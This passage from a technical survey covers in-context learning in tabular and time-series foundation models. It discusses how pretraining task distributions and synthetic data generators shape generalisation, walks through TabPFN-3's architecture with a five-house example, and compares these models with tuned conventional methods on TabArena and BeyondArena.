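In ten dimensions, a cap of 120° contains about 94% of the sphere, and a cap of 135° contains more than 99%. However, the switch stayed near 120° in three dimensions, where such a cap contains only 75% of the sphere. It also stayed there for transformers with two, three and ten layers.

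An ideal Bayesian predictor whose prior covered only the cap could not have done this, because it would settle on the nearest task inside the cap. If the cap ends at 120° and the true task lies at 175°, the nearest task is 55° away, which gives an expected squared error of 0.85, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The transformers did much better than this ideal predictor because they had not learned to match it during pretraining.

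Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of pretraining tasks, from 4 to 2,048, and trained 480 transformers in all. With too few tasks, the transformers failed on new tasks even inside the cap. With many tasks from a narrow cap, they could handle new tasks inside the cap but not outside it. They succeeded on the whole sphere only when the pretraining tasks were many and widely spread.

Specialisation also has benefits. Inside a narrow cap, the specialised transformers beat least squares when the context was short, because pretraining had already narrowed down roughly where the coefficients lay. For the 15° cap, they did worse than least squares when the context was long.

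The 120° figure is for this family of functions. The switch came at about 135° for a classification version, and at about 60° or 135° for small nonlinear networks, depending on how the experimenters drew the parameters. Goddard and colleagues also cite studies in which transformers failed when the test inputs followed a new distribution, when the relation between inputs and labels was of a new type, or when the test tasks were at right angles to all the pretraining tasks.

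### Matching the directions that matter

A cap gives equal weight to all the tasks inside it. In practice, some coefficients vary a lot between tasks and others hardly at all. Floor area might raise house prices by very different amounts in different towns, while age has nearly the same effect everywhere. Letey and colleagues described this variation with a covariance matrix C of the coefficients, using one matrix for pretraining and another for testing. They derived an exact formula for the test error of a simplified linear-attention model as its dimensions grow large.

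Part of that error measures misalignment. A simple version is the ratio of test variance to pretraining variance, averaged over the directions. Suppose two directions have pretraining variances of 1.8 and 0.2. If the test variances match the pretraining variances, the average is 1. If they are reversed, it is (0.2/1.8 + 1.8/0.2)/2, or about 4.6, because most of the test variation is now in a direction that hardly varied during pretraining. If all the test variation is in the first direction, with a variance of 2, the average falls to about 0.56. A test distribution narrower than the pretraining distribution can therefore be easier than an identical one.

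The exact measure replaces the inverse of the pretraining matrix with one that also takes account of noise, context length and the limited number of tasks:

$$e_{\text{misalign}}=\tfrac1d\,\mathrm{tr}(C_{\text{test}}\,\mathcal K).$$

Letey and colleagues tested this measure on a two-layer transformer with ordinary attention and 20 inputs. Its rank correlation with the test error was 0.99, where 1 would mean it ordered all the test distributions correctly. The simple ratio had a correlation of 0.96, and a standard similarity measure for neural networks had only 0.39.

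Adding pretraining tasks helps if they resemble the test tasks. When Letey and colleagues tested the linear model on directions along which the pretraining tasks varied little, adding tasks could increase its error. The likely reason is that with more tasks, the model learns more precisely which directions it can discount, and the test tasks depend on those directions.

Pretraining tasks that exactly match the test tasks aren't always best. With few pretraining tasks, the linear model sometimes did better when those tasks were more concentrated on the main directions than the test tasks were, because it learned a few directions well instead of many badly. Too much concentration hurt performance, and the benefit faded as the number of pretraining tasks grew.

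### Leaving room for unusual tasks

A developer who doesn't know the users' tasks can make unusual tasks more common in pretraining, which gives the task distribution heavier tails. Azizian and Hasan proved that heavier tails reduce one source of error and increase another.

One source is task selection, which means working out from the context which task generated it. For an ideal Bayesian predictor, they bound the expected distance between the inferred task and the true task θ* after T examples by

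$$\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\log\big(1/\pi(\theta^*)\big)}{T}+O\!\left(\frac{\log T}{T}\right),$$

where π is the density of the pretraining tasks and ρ, between 0 and 1, fixes how the distance is measured. The last term depends hardly at all on π, so the choice of pretraining tasks matters mainly through log(1/π(θ*)).

Suitable priors for tasks with a single coefficient include a normal distribution and a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails. If both have a variance of 1, then for a task six standard deviations from the centre, log(1/π) is 18.9 under the normal distribution and 7.7 under the Student distribution. The normal prior therefore needs about 2.5 times as many examples to make this term equally small. For a task one standard deviation from the centre, log(1/π) is smaller under the normal distribution, at 1.4 compared with 1.8.

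The other source of error is generalisation from a finite number N of pretraining tasks. Under heavy tails, a few extreme tasks can have a large influence, and a small sample may contain too many of them or none. Azizian and Hasan's bound contains the factor

$$\frac{\delta^{-1/q}}{\sqrt N}$$

when δ, the allowed probability that the bound fails, is small. Here q is the highest power of the task parameters whose average they assume to be finite, so heavier tails mean a smaller q. For δ = 0.01, the numerator is 10 for a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom and 1.7 for one with ten. Other constants in the bound also depend on q, so these numbers give only a rough idea of the cost.

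Azizian and Hasan trained transformers on linear regression with contexts of 64 examples, drawing the tasks from distributions with equal variance but different tails. With unlimited pretraining tasks, light-tailed distributions gave the lowest error on test tasks near the centre, and heavy-tailed ones gave the lowest error on tasks farther away. Heavy tails lost that advantage when there were few pretraining tasks. The pattern for unlimited tasks also appeared when the transformers predicted a random process that keeps returning to its mean.

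Azizian and Hasan's theory also predicts that series with long memory need more pretraining tasks, and they tested this on simulated processes. Cutting the number of tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error for a process with strong dependence on the distant past and barely changed it for one with weak dependence. They consider the trade-off directly relevant to tabular foundation models, but all their experiments used simulated problems of this kind.

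### Generating tables from random causes

For tables in general, there is no known sphere of tasks on which to measure an angle. Developers instead write generators that produce as many kinds of table as possible. The TabPFN models learn from random structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes plus noise. Prior Labs describes five steps for TabPFN-3:

1. Draw the size of the table and other general settings.
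2. Draw a random graph whose arrows point from causes to effects and never form a loop. Draw independent noise for each variable.
3. Fill in the variables that have no causes, then work along the arrows. At each variable, combine the values of its causes with a randomly chosen function.
4. Choose some variables as features and one as the target.
5. Apply final transformations to the finished table.

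A small example has four variables. The desirability of a location, L, and the size of a house, S, have no causes in the model. Distance from the centre is D = −L + noise, and price is P = S + 2L + noise. If L = 1, S = 0.5 and the two noise values are 0.2 and −0.1, then D = −0.8 and P = 2.4. New values of L, S and the noise produce each further row. The generator might keep S and D as features, make P the target and leave out L. Distance then helps to predict price without causing it, as often happens in real tables. For the next table, the generator uses a new causal graph and new functions.

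Prior Labs widened this generator for TabPFN-3, partly to address known weaknesses. TabPFN-2.5 had trouble with rapidly oscillating functions, so the company improved the generator's sine functions, and it reports that TabPFN-3 handles rapid oscillation well. It also added spatial patterns, tables with hundreds of classes and variables that influence one another over time. Other new tasks place the test rows outside the range of the labelled ones so that the network learns to extrapolate, which most tree-based models cannot do. Because TabPFN-3 also has a new architecture, we can't tell from its overall gain over TabPFN-2.5 how much the wider generator contributed.

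### Generating time series from kernels

KernelSynth, which Amazon introduced with the first Chronos, is a common generator for time series. It draws series from Gaussian processes, the random smooth functions used as a test case in the previous section. A kernel k(s, t) specifies how strongly the values at times s and t vary together. KernelSynth picks some basic kernels at random, adds or multiplies them, computes the resulting covariance between every pair of time steps, and draws a series with those covariances.

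Adding and multiplying a few basic kernels can produce many kinds of series. The linear kernel k(s, t) = s·t produces straight lines through zero, and a periodic kernel produces repeating patterns. Adding them gives a trend with a seasonal pattern on top. Multiplying them gives a seasonal pattern whose swings grow in proportion to time, so they are ten times as large at t = 10 as at t = 1.

Chronos-2 combines KernelSynth with three other generators. One builds series from random trends, seasonal patterns and irregularities, another makes each value depend on earlier ones, and a third simulates exponential smoothing, a classical forecasting method. Ansari and colleagues used these to generate 10 million single series. They also trained the model on about 50 million series made from real data with TSMixup, which takes weighted averages of several series.

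None of this teaches a network how one series affects another, so Ansari and colleagues coupled generated series. Some couplings act immediately, for example by mixing several series with a random matrix or a small random network. Others act with a delay, as when advertising raises sales a few weeks later. This produced about 12 million groups of 2 to 32 related series.

In *TiRex-2*, Podest, Pichler and colleagues (2026) tested how much each kind of coupling contributes to another forecaster. Their program takes existing single series during training and may use one to drive another directly, mix several, give them a shared long-run trend, connect them through linear or nonlinear causal graphs with delays, or leave them unlinked. They retrained the model without each of these six options in turn. On fev-bench, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks of which 68 involve several related series,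 each removal lowered the skill score for probabilistic forecasts by 2 to 3 points from 45.5. On GIFT-Eval, which mostly has single series, the effects were close to the variation between training runs. The drops on fev-bench are so similar that the variety of couplings may matter more than any particular one.

### Synthetic data alone, and what real data add

Synthetic data alone can produce a very strong model for tables. In Prior Labs' tests on the 51 datasets of the TabArena benchmark, TabPFN-3, trained only on synthetic tables, used a single forward pass and beat every other model, including tuned and ensembled baselines. It led the tuned and ensembled version of Real-TabPFN-2.5, an earlier model further trained on real tables, by 72 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 60%. A developer can therefore make up for a lack of real tables with a better generator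 and architecture.

For time series, Ansari and colleagues trained versions of Chronos-2 on different parts of the data. The table gives each version's skill scores for MASE, in per cent.

| Pretraining data | fev-bench | Chronos-Bench-II | GIFT-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and synthetic | 35.2 | 25.0 | 28.1 |
| Synthetic only | 32.9 | 24.6 | 25.9 |
| Real only | 28.9 | 23.3 | 25.8 |

The version trained only on real data scored low on fev-bench because its training data contained only single series, with no groups of related series. GIFT-Eval gives a fairer comparison. On that benchmark, training on real or synthetic data alone worked about equally well, and combining them worked better.

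The benefit of real data on GIFT-Eval may still be overstated. Podest and colleagues point out that Chronos-2's pretraining data included the training portions of GIFT-Eval datasets. For a zero-shot comparison, they used Chronos-2-Synth, a version trained only on synthetic data.

*Real-TabPFN* (Garg, Ali and colleagues, 2025) measured what real tables add to a model already pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic ones. The researchers continued training the second version of TabPFN for 20,000 steps on 71 real datasets, each with more than 10,000 rows. At each step, the network used 60% of the rows from one dataset to predict the labels of the rest. A very low learning rate and a penalty on large changes to the original weights kept it from forgetting its earlier training.

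They tested the result on 29 other datasets with up to 10,000 rows. They measured ROC-AUC, which for two classes is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and rescaled it on each dataset so that the best method scored 1 and the worst 0. The average rescaled score rose from 0.954 to 0.976.

The choice of real tables made a large difference. About 97,000 tables from the web crawl CommonCrawl, with roughly 100 rows each, made the model worse. A collection of 658 tables from GitTables, with about 1,000 rows each, improved it, and the 71 large datasets helped most. Garg, Ali and colleagues say the CommonCrawl tables hurt the model mainly because they were small.

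The gain from the large datasets may also come partly from their size. The original pretraining used contexts of 2,048 rows, while the continued training used up to 20,000, and the gain grew as these contexts got longer. Continued training on equally large synthetic tables would show how much of the gain depends on the data being real.

### Steering the generator towards failures

Most generators follow a fixed recipe, which their developers revise by hand between versions. *RAD-TFM* (ICML 2026) proposes adjusting the generator automatically to produce more datasets on which the model does badly. The adjustment uses the optimality gap, the difference between the model's performance on a dataset and the best achievable performance on it.

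The generator targets the gap between the model's accuracy and the best achievable accuracy, because selecting for high error alone could fill the training data with random labels. On a balanced dataset of coin flips, the model and the best possible method both get 50%, so the gap is zero. If the model gets 80% on a dataset where 95% is achievable, the gap is 15 points and further training there could help. The method also keeps the generated data close to real datasets from a chosen domain, so that the generator doesn't produce difficult but unrealistic problems.

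The method raised the mean normalised AUC of the second version of TabPFN by up to 11% across six benchmarks. It used 100,000 additional synthetic datasets, less than 0.1% of the number in the original pretraining. The gain reflects both the search for weaknesses and adaptation to a domain, so the search alone may account for only part of it.

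## How tabular models read a new table

The generators can produce tables of almost any shape, but a network's weights have fixed dimensions. The same weights must work for 4 columns or 400, and for areas in square metres or square feet. They must also handle missing cells and class labels that never occurred in pretraining. The order of rows and columns rarely carries information, so ideally it should not affect the prediction.

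The first version of TabPFN represented each row as a token. The second gave every cell its own token and alternated between attention across rows and attention across columns, which improved predictions but required a lot of computation on large tables. *TabICL* (2025) introduced a design that needs less computation. It processes the columns, then compresses each row into one vector before comparing the rows. TabPFN-3, released in May 2026, uses this design and several improvements from *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026).

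### Five houses in TabPFN-3

Suppose the estate agent wants to know how the sale of house E will go.

| House | Area (m²) | Age (years) | Distance (km) | Rooms | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 | sold fast |
| B | 75 | missing | 1.0 | 3 | sold fast |
| C | 140 | 40 | 6.0 | 5 | sold slowly |
| D | 95 | 60 | 9.0 | 4 | withdrawn |
| E | 70 | 10 | 0.8 | 3 | ? |

The software first rescales each column, which removes the units. It also attaches a yes-or-no indicator to each cell, so the network can distinguish B's missing age from a real one.

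The network then groups each column with two others. Counting columns from 0 and wrapping around at the end, column j joins columns j + 1 and j + 3. Area therefore goes with age and rooms, and age goes with distance and area. One linear layer, the same for all groups, turns each triplet in each row into a vector of 128 numbers:

$$e_{i,j}=\mathrm{Lin}\big(x_{i,j},\;x_{i,(j+1)\bmod m},\;x_{i,(j+3)\bmod m}\big),$$

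where i is the row and m the number of columns. Because all groups share the layer, it works for any m. In the labelled rows, the network also adds a learned vector for the row's class, so all of A's cells carry the information that A sold fast.

Grouping addresses a problem with embedding each column separately. Suppose two columns hold the scores of two dice. Both have the same distribution, so a network that ignores column order may be unable to tell them apart, and would then give a roll of 2 and 5 the same representation as 5 and 2. If the label depends only on the first die, that representation doesn't show which score determines it. Triplets combine each column with different neighbours, and Qu and colleagues chose the shifts so that in tables with at least seven columns, no two columns share more than one triplet. The class vectors also help, because two columns with the same distribution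 usually relate differently to the label.

Next, the column stage relates each cell to the rest of its column. Comparing every pair of cells would take too long in a tall table, so 128 learned vectors, called inducing points, first summarize the labelled cells. Every cell then draws on that summary. After this stage, the vector for E's area can reflect that 70 m² is small for this table and that small houses sold fast.

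In the row stage, four extra tokens collect information from all the cells of a row through attention. Each token yields a vector of 128 numbers, and the four vectors are joined end to end into a row vector of 512. This reduces a row with 200 columns from 25,600 numbers to 512, though a row with four columns stays the same size.

The last stage is a 24-layer transformer that works only on row vectors. The labelled houses A to D attend to one another, and E attends to them. No labelled house attends to E, so adding more unsold houses to the same request doesn't change the prediction for E.

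### The class decoder

To turn E's final vector into probabilities, Prior Labs uses one more round of attention, in which the values are the labels themselves:

$$p=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i^{(h)}\,y_i.$$

The vector yᵢ has a 1 in the position of row i's class and 0 elsewhere. The attention shares αᵢ come from comparing E's query with the keys of the labelled rows. H is the number of heads, which are separate attention computations, each with its own weights. TabPFN-3 has six heads in this step.

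This example uses two heads for simplicity. One gives houses A to D shares of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, and the other gives them 0.40, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05, so the averages are 0.50, 0.275, 0.15 and 0.075. A and B both sold fast, so their averages are added to give E a 0.775 probability of a fast sale. E's probability is 0.15 for a slow sale and 0.075 for withdrawal.

The decoder's weights don't depend on the number of classes, and it uses no information about what a class means. It can't predict a class that has no labelled row, because no term in the sum would contribute to that class. TabPFN-3 is still limited to 160 classes, because the class vectors added at the start come from a learned list of that length. TabICLv2 was trained on at most 10 classes, so it has to break up larger problems, for example by splitting class 37 into the digits 3 and 7 in its column stage.

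To predict a price, the model instead uses a small network to convert the final row vector into probabilities for 5,000 price buckets, so the output isn't limited to an average of prices in the context.

TabPFN's second version, an earlier model, behaved similarly without such a decoder. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used the attention shares from one of its late layers as weights in a vote over the labels. The vote's probabilities had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's own, though the match was weaker for problems with many classes.

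### Does the order of rows, columns or classes matter?

The row vectors carry no position, so shuffling the labelled houses doesn't change the predictions. Column order can change them slightly, because it determines the triplets and TabPFN-3 adds position codes in the row stage. Of the three model families that Biloš and colleagues examined, only Mitra, which has no position codes, made predictions that were completely unaffected by column order. But the others' predictions hardly depended on it. Removing the position codes from TabICLv2 made its predictions exactly independent of cyclic shifts of the columns and left its accuracy essentially unchanged.

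None of the classification models was designed to give the same predictions regardless of how the classes are numbered. In TabPFN-3, the decoder treats all classes alike, but each class number has a different learned vector, so calling "sold fast" class 2 instead of class 1 could still shift the probabilities a little. Averaging the predictions over several reordered copies of the table reduces such effects.

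### Ranks and waves in TabPFN-3.5

TabPFN-3 handled skewed columns by running on copies of the table, each transformed differently. TabPFN-3.5, released in September 2026, replaces most of this by encoding each value in more than one way (Prior Labs, *TabPFN-3.5*, 2026).

One encoding uses each value's rank, meaning its position in the sorted column. If house D were a castle of 2,000 m², standard scaling, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, would turn the four labelled areas into −0.62, −0.60, −0.52 and 1.73, so the three ordinary houses would look almost the same. The ranks of the four areas are evenly spaced, at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. House E, with one labelled area below it and three above, gets 0.25. These ranks stay the same if the agent records the logarithm of the area instead. The network receives each rank as the values of a few slow sine and cosine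 waves, along with the scaled area, because ranks alone would not show how much larger the castle is.

The other addition, Fourier encoding, amplifies small differences between values. It multiplies the scaled value by 32 learned frequencies and takes the sine and cosine of each product. Suppose a column stores 1,000 postcodes as the numbers 1 to 1,000, each equally common. After scaling, neighbouring codes differ by only about 0.0035, which may barely change a linear layer's output. Multiplying by a frequency of 300 turns that difference into an angle of about 60 degrees. Codes with similar numbers can then get very different representations, which is useful when the numbering is arbitrary.

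### The cost of a million rows

In the final stage, every labelled row attends to every other, so going from a thousand rows to a million multiplies the number of comparisons by a million. The sizes for which Prior Labs has validated or recommends each version grew as follows:

| Version | Rows | Columns | Parameters (classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN-2 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 million |
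| TabPFN-2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 or 100,000 or 1,000 | 200 or 2,000 or 20,000 | 53 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

TabPFN-2.5 handled 100 times as many rows as the first version with fewer than half the parameters, so larger networks don't explain the growth. Compressing the rows contributed a lot. For n rows and m columns, Qu and colleagues report that cell-by-cell attention takes on the order of n²m + nm² operations, while the compressed design takes on the order of n² + nm². With a million rows and 200 columns, the compressed design needs about 190 times fewer operations, ignoring constant factors. However, compression may lose detail in a row with very many informative columns, and Prior Labs identifies this early compression as a possible bottleneck on tables that are both long and wide.

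Memory is a separate limit. Before compression, a table of that size becomes 25.6 billion numbers, which take up about 51 GB at two bytes each. TabPFN-3 avoids holding them all at once by processing the table in chunks. It first computes the column summaries from all the labelled rows, a few columns at a time. Once those summaries are fixed, it can compute each row's vector separately, so it processes the rows in chunks too. The result is the same as without chunking, and a million rows fit on one 80 GB graphics processor. TabICLv2 instead moves intermediate results to disk, and processes a million rows with 500 columns in 450 seconds.

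Long contexts also dilute attention. Suppose one relevant row has a score of 8 and all the others score 0. That row receives a 0.75 share of the attention among 1,000 rows, but only 0.003 among a million. TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 therefore rescale the queries by a learned function of log n, where n is the number of labelled rows. Log n doubles between 1,000 and a million, so scaling in proportion to it would raise the score to 16 and the share to 0.90. Qu and colleagues tested their rescaling by hiding one relevant example among irrelevant ones. Accuracy was still 100% with 15,000 irrelevant examples, while the version without rescaling failed.

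When a table has too many rows to fit in memory, a user can select which ones to put in the context. In *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models*, Ning, Biloš and colleagues (2026) could run TabPFN-3 with 4 million labelled rows but not 4.5 million. They used the model's attention to pick relevant rows from a pool of 10 million physics records. This lowered the log loss by 3.5% compared with using 4 million rows without this selection, but took 3.9 times as much compute. On another dataset, the same method raised the log loss from 0.015 to 0.230. It selected the same few rows for many queries, and the rare class, which was 1.7% of the full data, typically made up 40% of the selected contexts.

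### What caching saves, and what a changed row costs

By default, TabPFN reprocesses the labelled rows at every prediction call, according to Prior Labs' *faster performance with cache*. Because those rows never attend to the query, the software can instead process them once and store the column summaries, each layer's keys and values, and the decoder's inputs.

Queries in TabPFN-3 use one set of keys and values per layer instead of eight, which keeps the cache small. Each labelled row needs 64 numbers for its key and 64 for its value in each of 24 layers. At two bytes per number, that is 6.1 GB for a million rows, and the final row vectors add 1 GB. Building the cache takes about 107 seconds on an H100 graphics processor for one copy of the table, so the default eight copies, processed one after another, would take about 14 minutes. Later predictions take 0.1 to 3 milliseconds per row in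 batches of 100. TabPFN-3.5 doubles the width of the row vectors but keeps the cache about the same size.

Changing a labelled row makes the cache invalid. If the agent corrects house D's outcome from withdrawn to sold slowly, D's class vector changes in all its cells, which changes the summaries of all four columns. These summaries feed into the vectors of A, B and C, and so into every stored key and value. Adding or deleting a sale has the same effect. In each case the software must process all the labelled rows again, whereas for a new unsold house it processes only that house's row.

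Boosted trees generally need refitting after such a change too, but their predictions take much less computation. A model with 500 trees of depth 6 runs at most 3,000 yes-or-no tests per house, regardless of how many sales it was trained on. With a million labelled rows, TabPFN-3 compares each query with a million keys in each of 8 heads in each of 24 layers, which makes 192 million comparisons for each copy of the table. Caching removes the work on the labelled rows but not these comparisons.

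Prior Labs therefore offers to distil TabPFN into a small network or a set of trees for one dataset. The distilled model runs on an ordinary processor in under a millisecond and keeps most of the accuracy, but it is once again a model fitted to a single dataset. *Closing the Context Gap* (Zeldes, 2026) keeps the pretrained network but gives it fewer labelled rows, and fits a linear correction that moves its internal vectors towards those it would compute from the full table. With 10% of the rows, the corrected TabPFN-3 typically did as well as an uncorrected one with about 23%.

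A more radical option is to replace the growing cache with a memory of fixed size, so that the computation needed for a prediction would not depend on the number of labelled rows. Schnurr, Sarnthein and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning*, trained such networks on up to 1,000 rows. The networks that update this memory row by row performed worse beyond two to four times that length because the updates became unstable, not because the memory was too small. After the researchers weakened later updates and let every query use the final memory, the best design came close to the performance of ordinary attention.

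### When extra computation becomes fitting

TabPFN-3.5 averages eight predictions by default, each from a copy of the table with a different ordering. The labels aren't used to choose the orderings, and every prediction has equal weight, so this averaging isn't fitting. On TabPFN-3, Ning and colleagues found that using 32 copies instead of eight reduced the error by 0.6%, and using 64 brought no clear further improvement.

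They then ran TabPFN-3 with 96 different settings. Averaging all 96 predictions with equal weight increased the error by 3.7%. Choosing a combination by its error on held-out labelled rows reduced the error by 2.4%, but this advantage disappeared when only an eighth of those rows were available for the choice. The pretrained weights never changed, but this is the same search over settings that the agent used for boosted trees. The combined predictor depends on choices learned from this dataset, so it's reasonable to call that fitting.

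Changing the weights is fitting by any definition, even when few of them change. Ning and colleagues also trained a correction δ to the way TabPFN-3 compares queries and keys, replacing the sum Σ q_c k_c with Σ (1 + δ_c) q_c k_c. This amounts to learning which aspects of a row matter for similarity in one dataset. The correction has about 13,000 parameters and improved accuracy about as much as retraining all 58 million. Over 51 datasets, it took 6.6 hours of GPU time, compared with 247.5 hours for the search over settings, so the amount of computation is a poor guide to whether a method adjusts weights. Ning and colleagues count all of these methods as "test-time compute".

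Prior Labs' commercial "Thinking" mode "runs an optimization over the training set at fit time", according to the company's tutorial *experiment with thinking mode*, although the company also describes it as additional computation at inference time. On 57,000 truck records with 170 sensor readings, fitting takes about 20 minutes instead of seconds, and prediction time stays the same. Prior Labs' *thinking mode* guide says that users choose the metric to optimise and can save the fitted result for later predictions. The company keeps the method secret. The blog post *What is TabPFN's Thinking mode?* suggests that it is a search guided by validation error. The post considers gradient-based fine-tuning unlikely because users can choose metrics such as accuracy, which have no useful gradient. Either way, the mode uses the labels to optimise something for one dataset, so it is better treated as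 fitting on top of in-context learning.

Thinking mode can also overfit. In one of the tutorial's tests, the labelled rows came from two wilderness areas and the test rows from a third. Standard TabPFN-3.5 had a log loss of 0.741, and Thinking mode increased the loss to 0.845 because it had optimised for the two known areas. When the user specified each row's area, so that internal validation held out whole areas, the loss fell to 0.688.

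## Tabular models against models tuned on each dataset

On benchmarks that hold out random rows, the best in-context models now beat conventional models tuned for hours on the same data. Their lead shrinks or disappears on tables with more than 100,000 rows, and also when the test rows come from entities, such as a new hospital, that don't appear in the labelled rows.

### TabArena and hours of tuning

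TabArena is a public benchmark of 51 real tables, most with 500 to 100,000 training rows. It scores methods on 816 random splits of these tables and uses the scores to give each method an Elo rating. The table below gives ratings and median times from Prior Labs' report on TabPFN-3.5.

| Method | Elo | Fitting (s per 1,000 rows) | Predicting (s per 1,000 rows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,866 | 1.8 | 0.44 |
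| AutoGluon 1.6, noncommercial | 1,786 | 14.5 | 0.82 |
| TabFM | 1,780 | 17.1 | 7.0 |
| AutoGluon 1.6, extreme | 1,737 | 11.6 | 0.61 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,631 | 1.3 | 0.38 |
| TabICLv2 | 1,565 | 0.7 | 0.13 |
| RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | 1,474 | 2,951 | 12.0 |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,404 | 417 | 2.6 |
| CatBoost, tuned and ensembled | 1,394 | 1,346 | 0.34 |
| XGBoost, tuned and ensembled | 1,352 | 693 | 1.7 |

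TabFM is a tabular foundation model that Google released in June 2026. RealMLP is a neural network that users train on each dataset, and LightGBM, CatBoost and XGBoost are programs for fitting gradient-boosted trees. AutoGluon automatically tunes many models and combines them, and here it had a limit of four hours.

With default settings and unchanged weights, TabPFN-3.5 leads RealMLP, the best conventional model, by 392 points, so it should win on about nine splits in ten. Even TabICLv2, an older model, leads RealMLP by 91 points and should win on about 63% of splits.

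The order at the top is less certain. TabPFN-3.5 is 86 points ahead of TabFM, but their uncertainty ranges overlap (1,801 to 1,953 for TabPFN-3.5 and 1,685 to 1,879 for TabFM). AutoGluon comes close to both, but AutoGluon 1.6 combines foundation models with other models, so its rating doesn't reflect conventional fitting alone.

At these rates, tuning RealMLP on a table of 5,000 rows takes about four hours, while preparing TabPFN-3.5 takes about nine seconds. The comparison is not exact, because Prior Labs timed the foundation models itself, after removing overheads from the benchmark's software, but used TabArena's own timings for the conventional models. That difference is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Conventional models can still be faster at prediction once fitted. A single tuned CatBoost model, rated 1,382, predicts 1,000 rows in 0.04 seconds, about a tenth of the time TabPFN-3.5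 takes.

In TabArena, TabPFN-3.5's advantage is greater on larger tables. It leads RealMLP by 341 points on the 36 tables with up to 10,000 training rows, an expected win rate of 88%, and by 685 points on the 15 larger tables, an expected win rate of 98%.

TabFM does slightly better than TabPFN-3.5 on TabArena's other main measure, improvability, which is the percentage by which a model's error would fall if the user switched to the best method for that dataset. TabFM averages 6.1% and TabPFN-3.5 averages 7.0%. This measure can make tiny differences in AUC look large. If a model has an AUC of 0.998 and the best method has 0.999, their errors are 0.002 and 0.001, so the improvability is 50%. An increase in AUC from 0.80 to 0.85 gives only 25%. Prior Labs, which developed TabPFN-3.5, attributes most of the model's shortfall to two datasets where AUC is already above 0.997, one on contaminants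 in hazelnut spread and one on bankruptcies of Polish companies.

### BeyondArena's 142 datasets

Random splits suit only some applications. An investigator who looks for fraud among past payments can test a model on random rows, but a bank that wants to block fraudulent payments as they arrive has to test it on later payments. Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues (*Beyond IID*, 2026) therefore built BeyondArena, a benchmark that splits each dataset to match how people would use it. They examined 1,128 datasets by hand and kept 142. Most of the others were duplicates, did not represent a real application or did not come from a prediction task. The benchmark uses random splits for 103 datasets, temporal splits for 21 and grouped splits for 18.

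The benchmark compares 11 models. Three are foundation models that predict in context: TabICLv2, TabPFN-2.6 and TabDPT. The other eight are a linear model, five kinds of tree ensemble and two neural networks, RealMLP and TabM. For each of these eight, the researchers tried 25 random configurations and combined the results into an ensemble, but they did not fine-tune the foundation models. The whole benchmark took more than 16 years of computing time and cost about $50,000.

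No method wins on every measure, as the leading entries show. The scale gives XGBoost with default settings 1,000 points.

| Method | Elo | Improvability | Datasets won |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, tuned and ensembled | 1,283 | 10.3% | 9.9 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | 1,224 | 9.6% | 24.5 |
| TabM, tuned and ensembled | 1,212 | 11.8% | 5.1 |
| CatBoost, tuned and ensembled | 1,208 | 12.4% | 6.4 |
| TabICLv2 | 1,205 | 9.8% | 33.3 |

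RealMLP has the highest Elo because it does fairly well on almost every dataset. TabICLv2 comes first more than three times as often, but it does badly on enough of the other datasets that its Elo, which is based on pairwise comparisons, is lower. In significance tests by Purucker and colleagues, foundation models significantly outperformed all the others on 49% of the datasets, and at least one matched the best conventional model on another 21%. Conventional models were significantly better on the remaining 42 datasets.

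A user with time to try both kinds of model will therefore often find the foundation model at least as good. RealMLP would have been a slightly safer choice for someone who could try only one model and had time to tune it. Without tuning, the foundation models scored higher than every conventional model, the best of which was CatBoost at 1,139 points.

Some of the benchmark's design choices may have held back the conventional models. The search covered only twenty-five configurations, which is small. The main results also leave out adjusting the predicted probabilities after fitting, which would have improved most of these models on problems with several classes, especially the tree models.

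### Large tables and unseen groups

TabICLv2 had the best average rank on random splits and on tables with fewer than 1,000 training rows. TabPFN-2.6 ranked best on tables with 1,000 to 10,000 training rows. RealMLP ranked best on grouped and temporal splits, and on tables with more than 10,000 rows, more than 100 columns, or text. CatBoost ranked best on tables with a column of more than 50 categories, such as postcodes.

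These categories overlap. For example, 57% of the temporal datasets have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the rest. In its summary of the benchmark, Prior Labs listed these weaknesses of foundation models: grouped and temporal splits, many rows, many columns, text, and columns with many categories. A regression in an appendix to *Beyond IID* separates the effects of these properties and finds far fewer weaknesses. Purucker and colleagues took the best foundation model's rank among 28 entries, including TabPFN-3, on each dataset and estimated how many places it loses when a dataset has a given property.

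| Property of the dataset | Places lost, property considered alone | Places lost, other properties held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 training rows | 9.3 | 8.0 |
| Grouped split | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Column with more than 50 categories | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Temporal split | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| More than 100 columns | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| Text | −0.5 | −1.3 |

Only table size and grouped splits have a statistically significant effect when the other properties are held fixed. The foundation models' weaker results on temporal splits seem to come mostly from the size of those tables. However, the interval for the effect of temporal splits runs from −2.8 to 3.1 places, so the splits themselves could still have a moderate effect.

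The foundation models also fall behind suddenly as tables grow. On a scale where 0 is the best of 27 methods and 1 the worst, their average error was 0.18 on tables with 100 to 1,000 training rows, 0.14 with 1,000 to 10,000, and 0.21 with 10,000 to 100,000. Those three values are statistically indistinguishable, but above 100,000 rows the error was 0.53. RealMLP's lead between 10,000 and 100,000 rows therefore suggests a close contest more than a failure of in-context learning.

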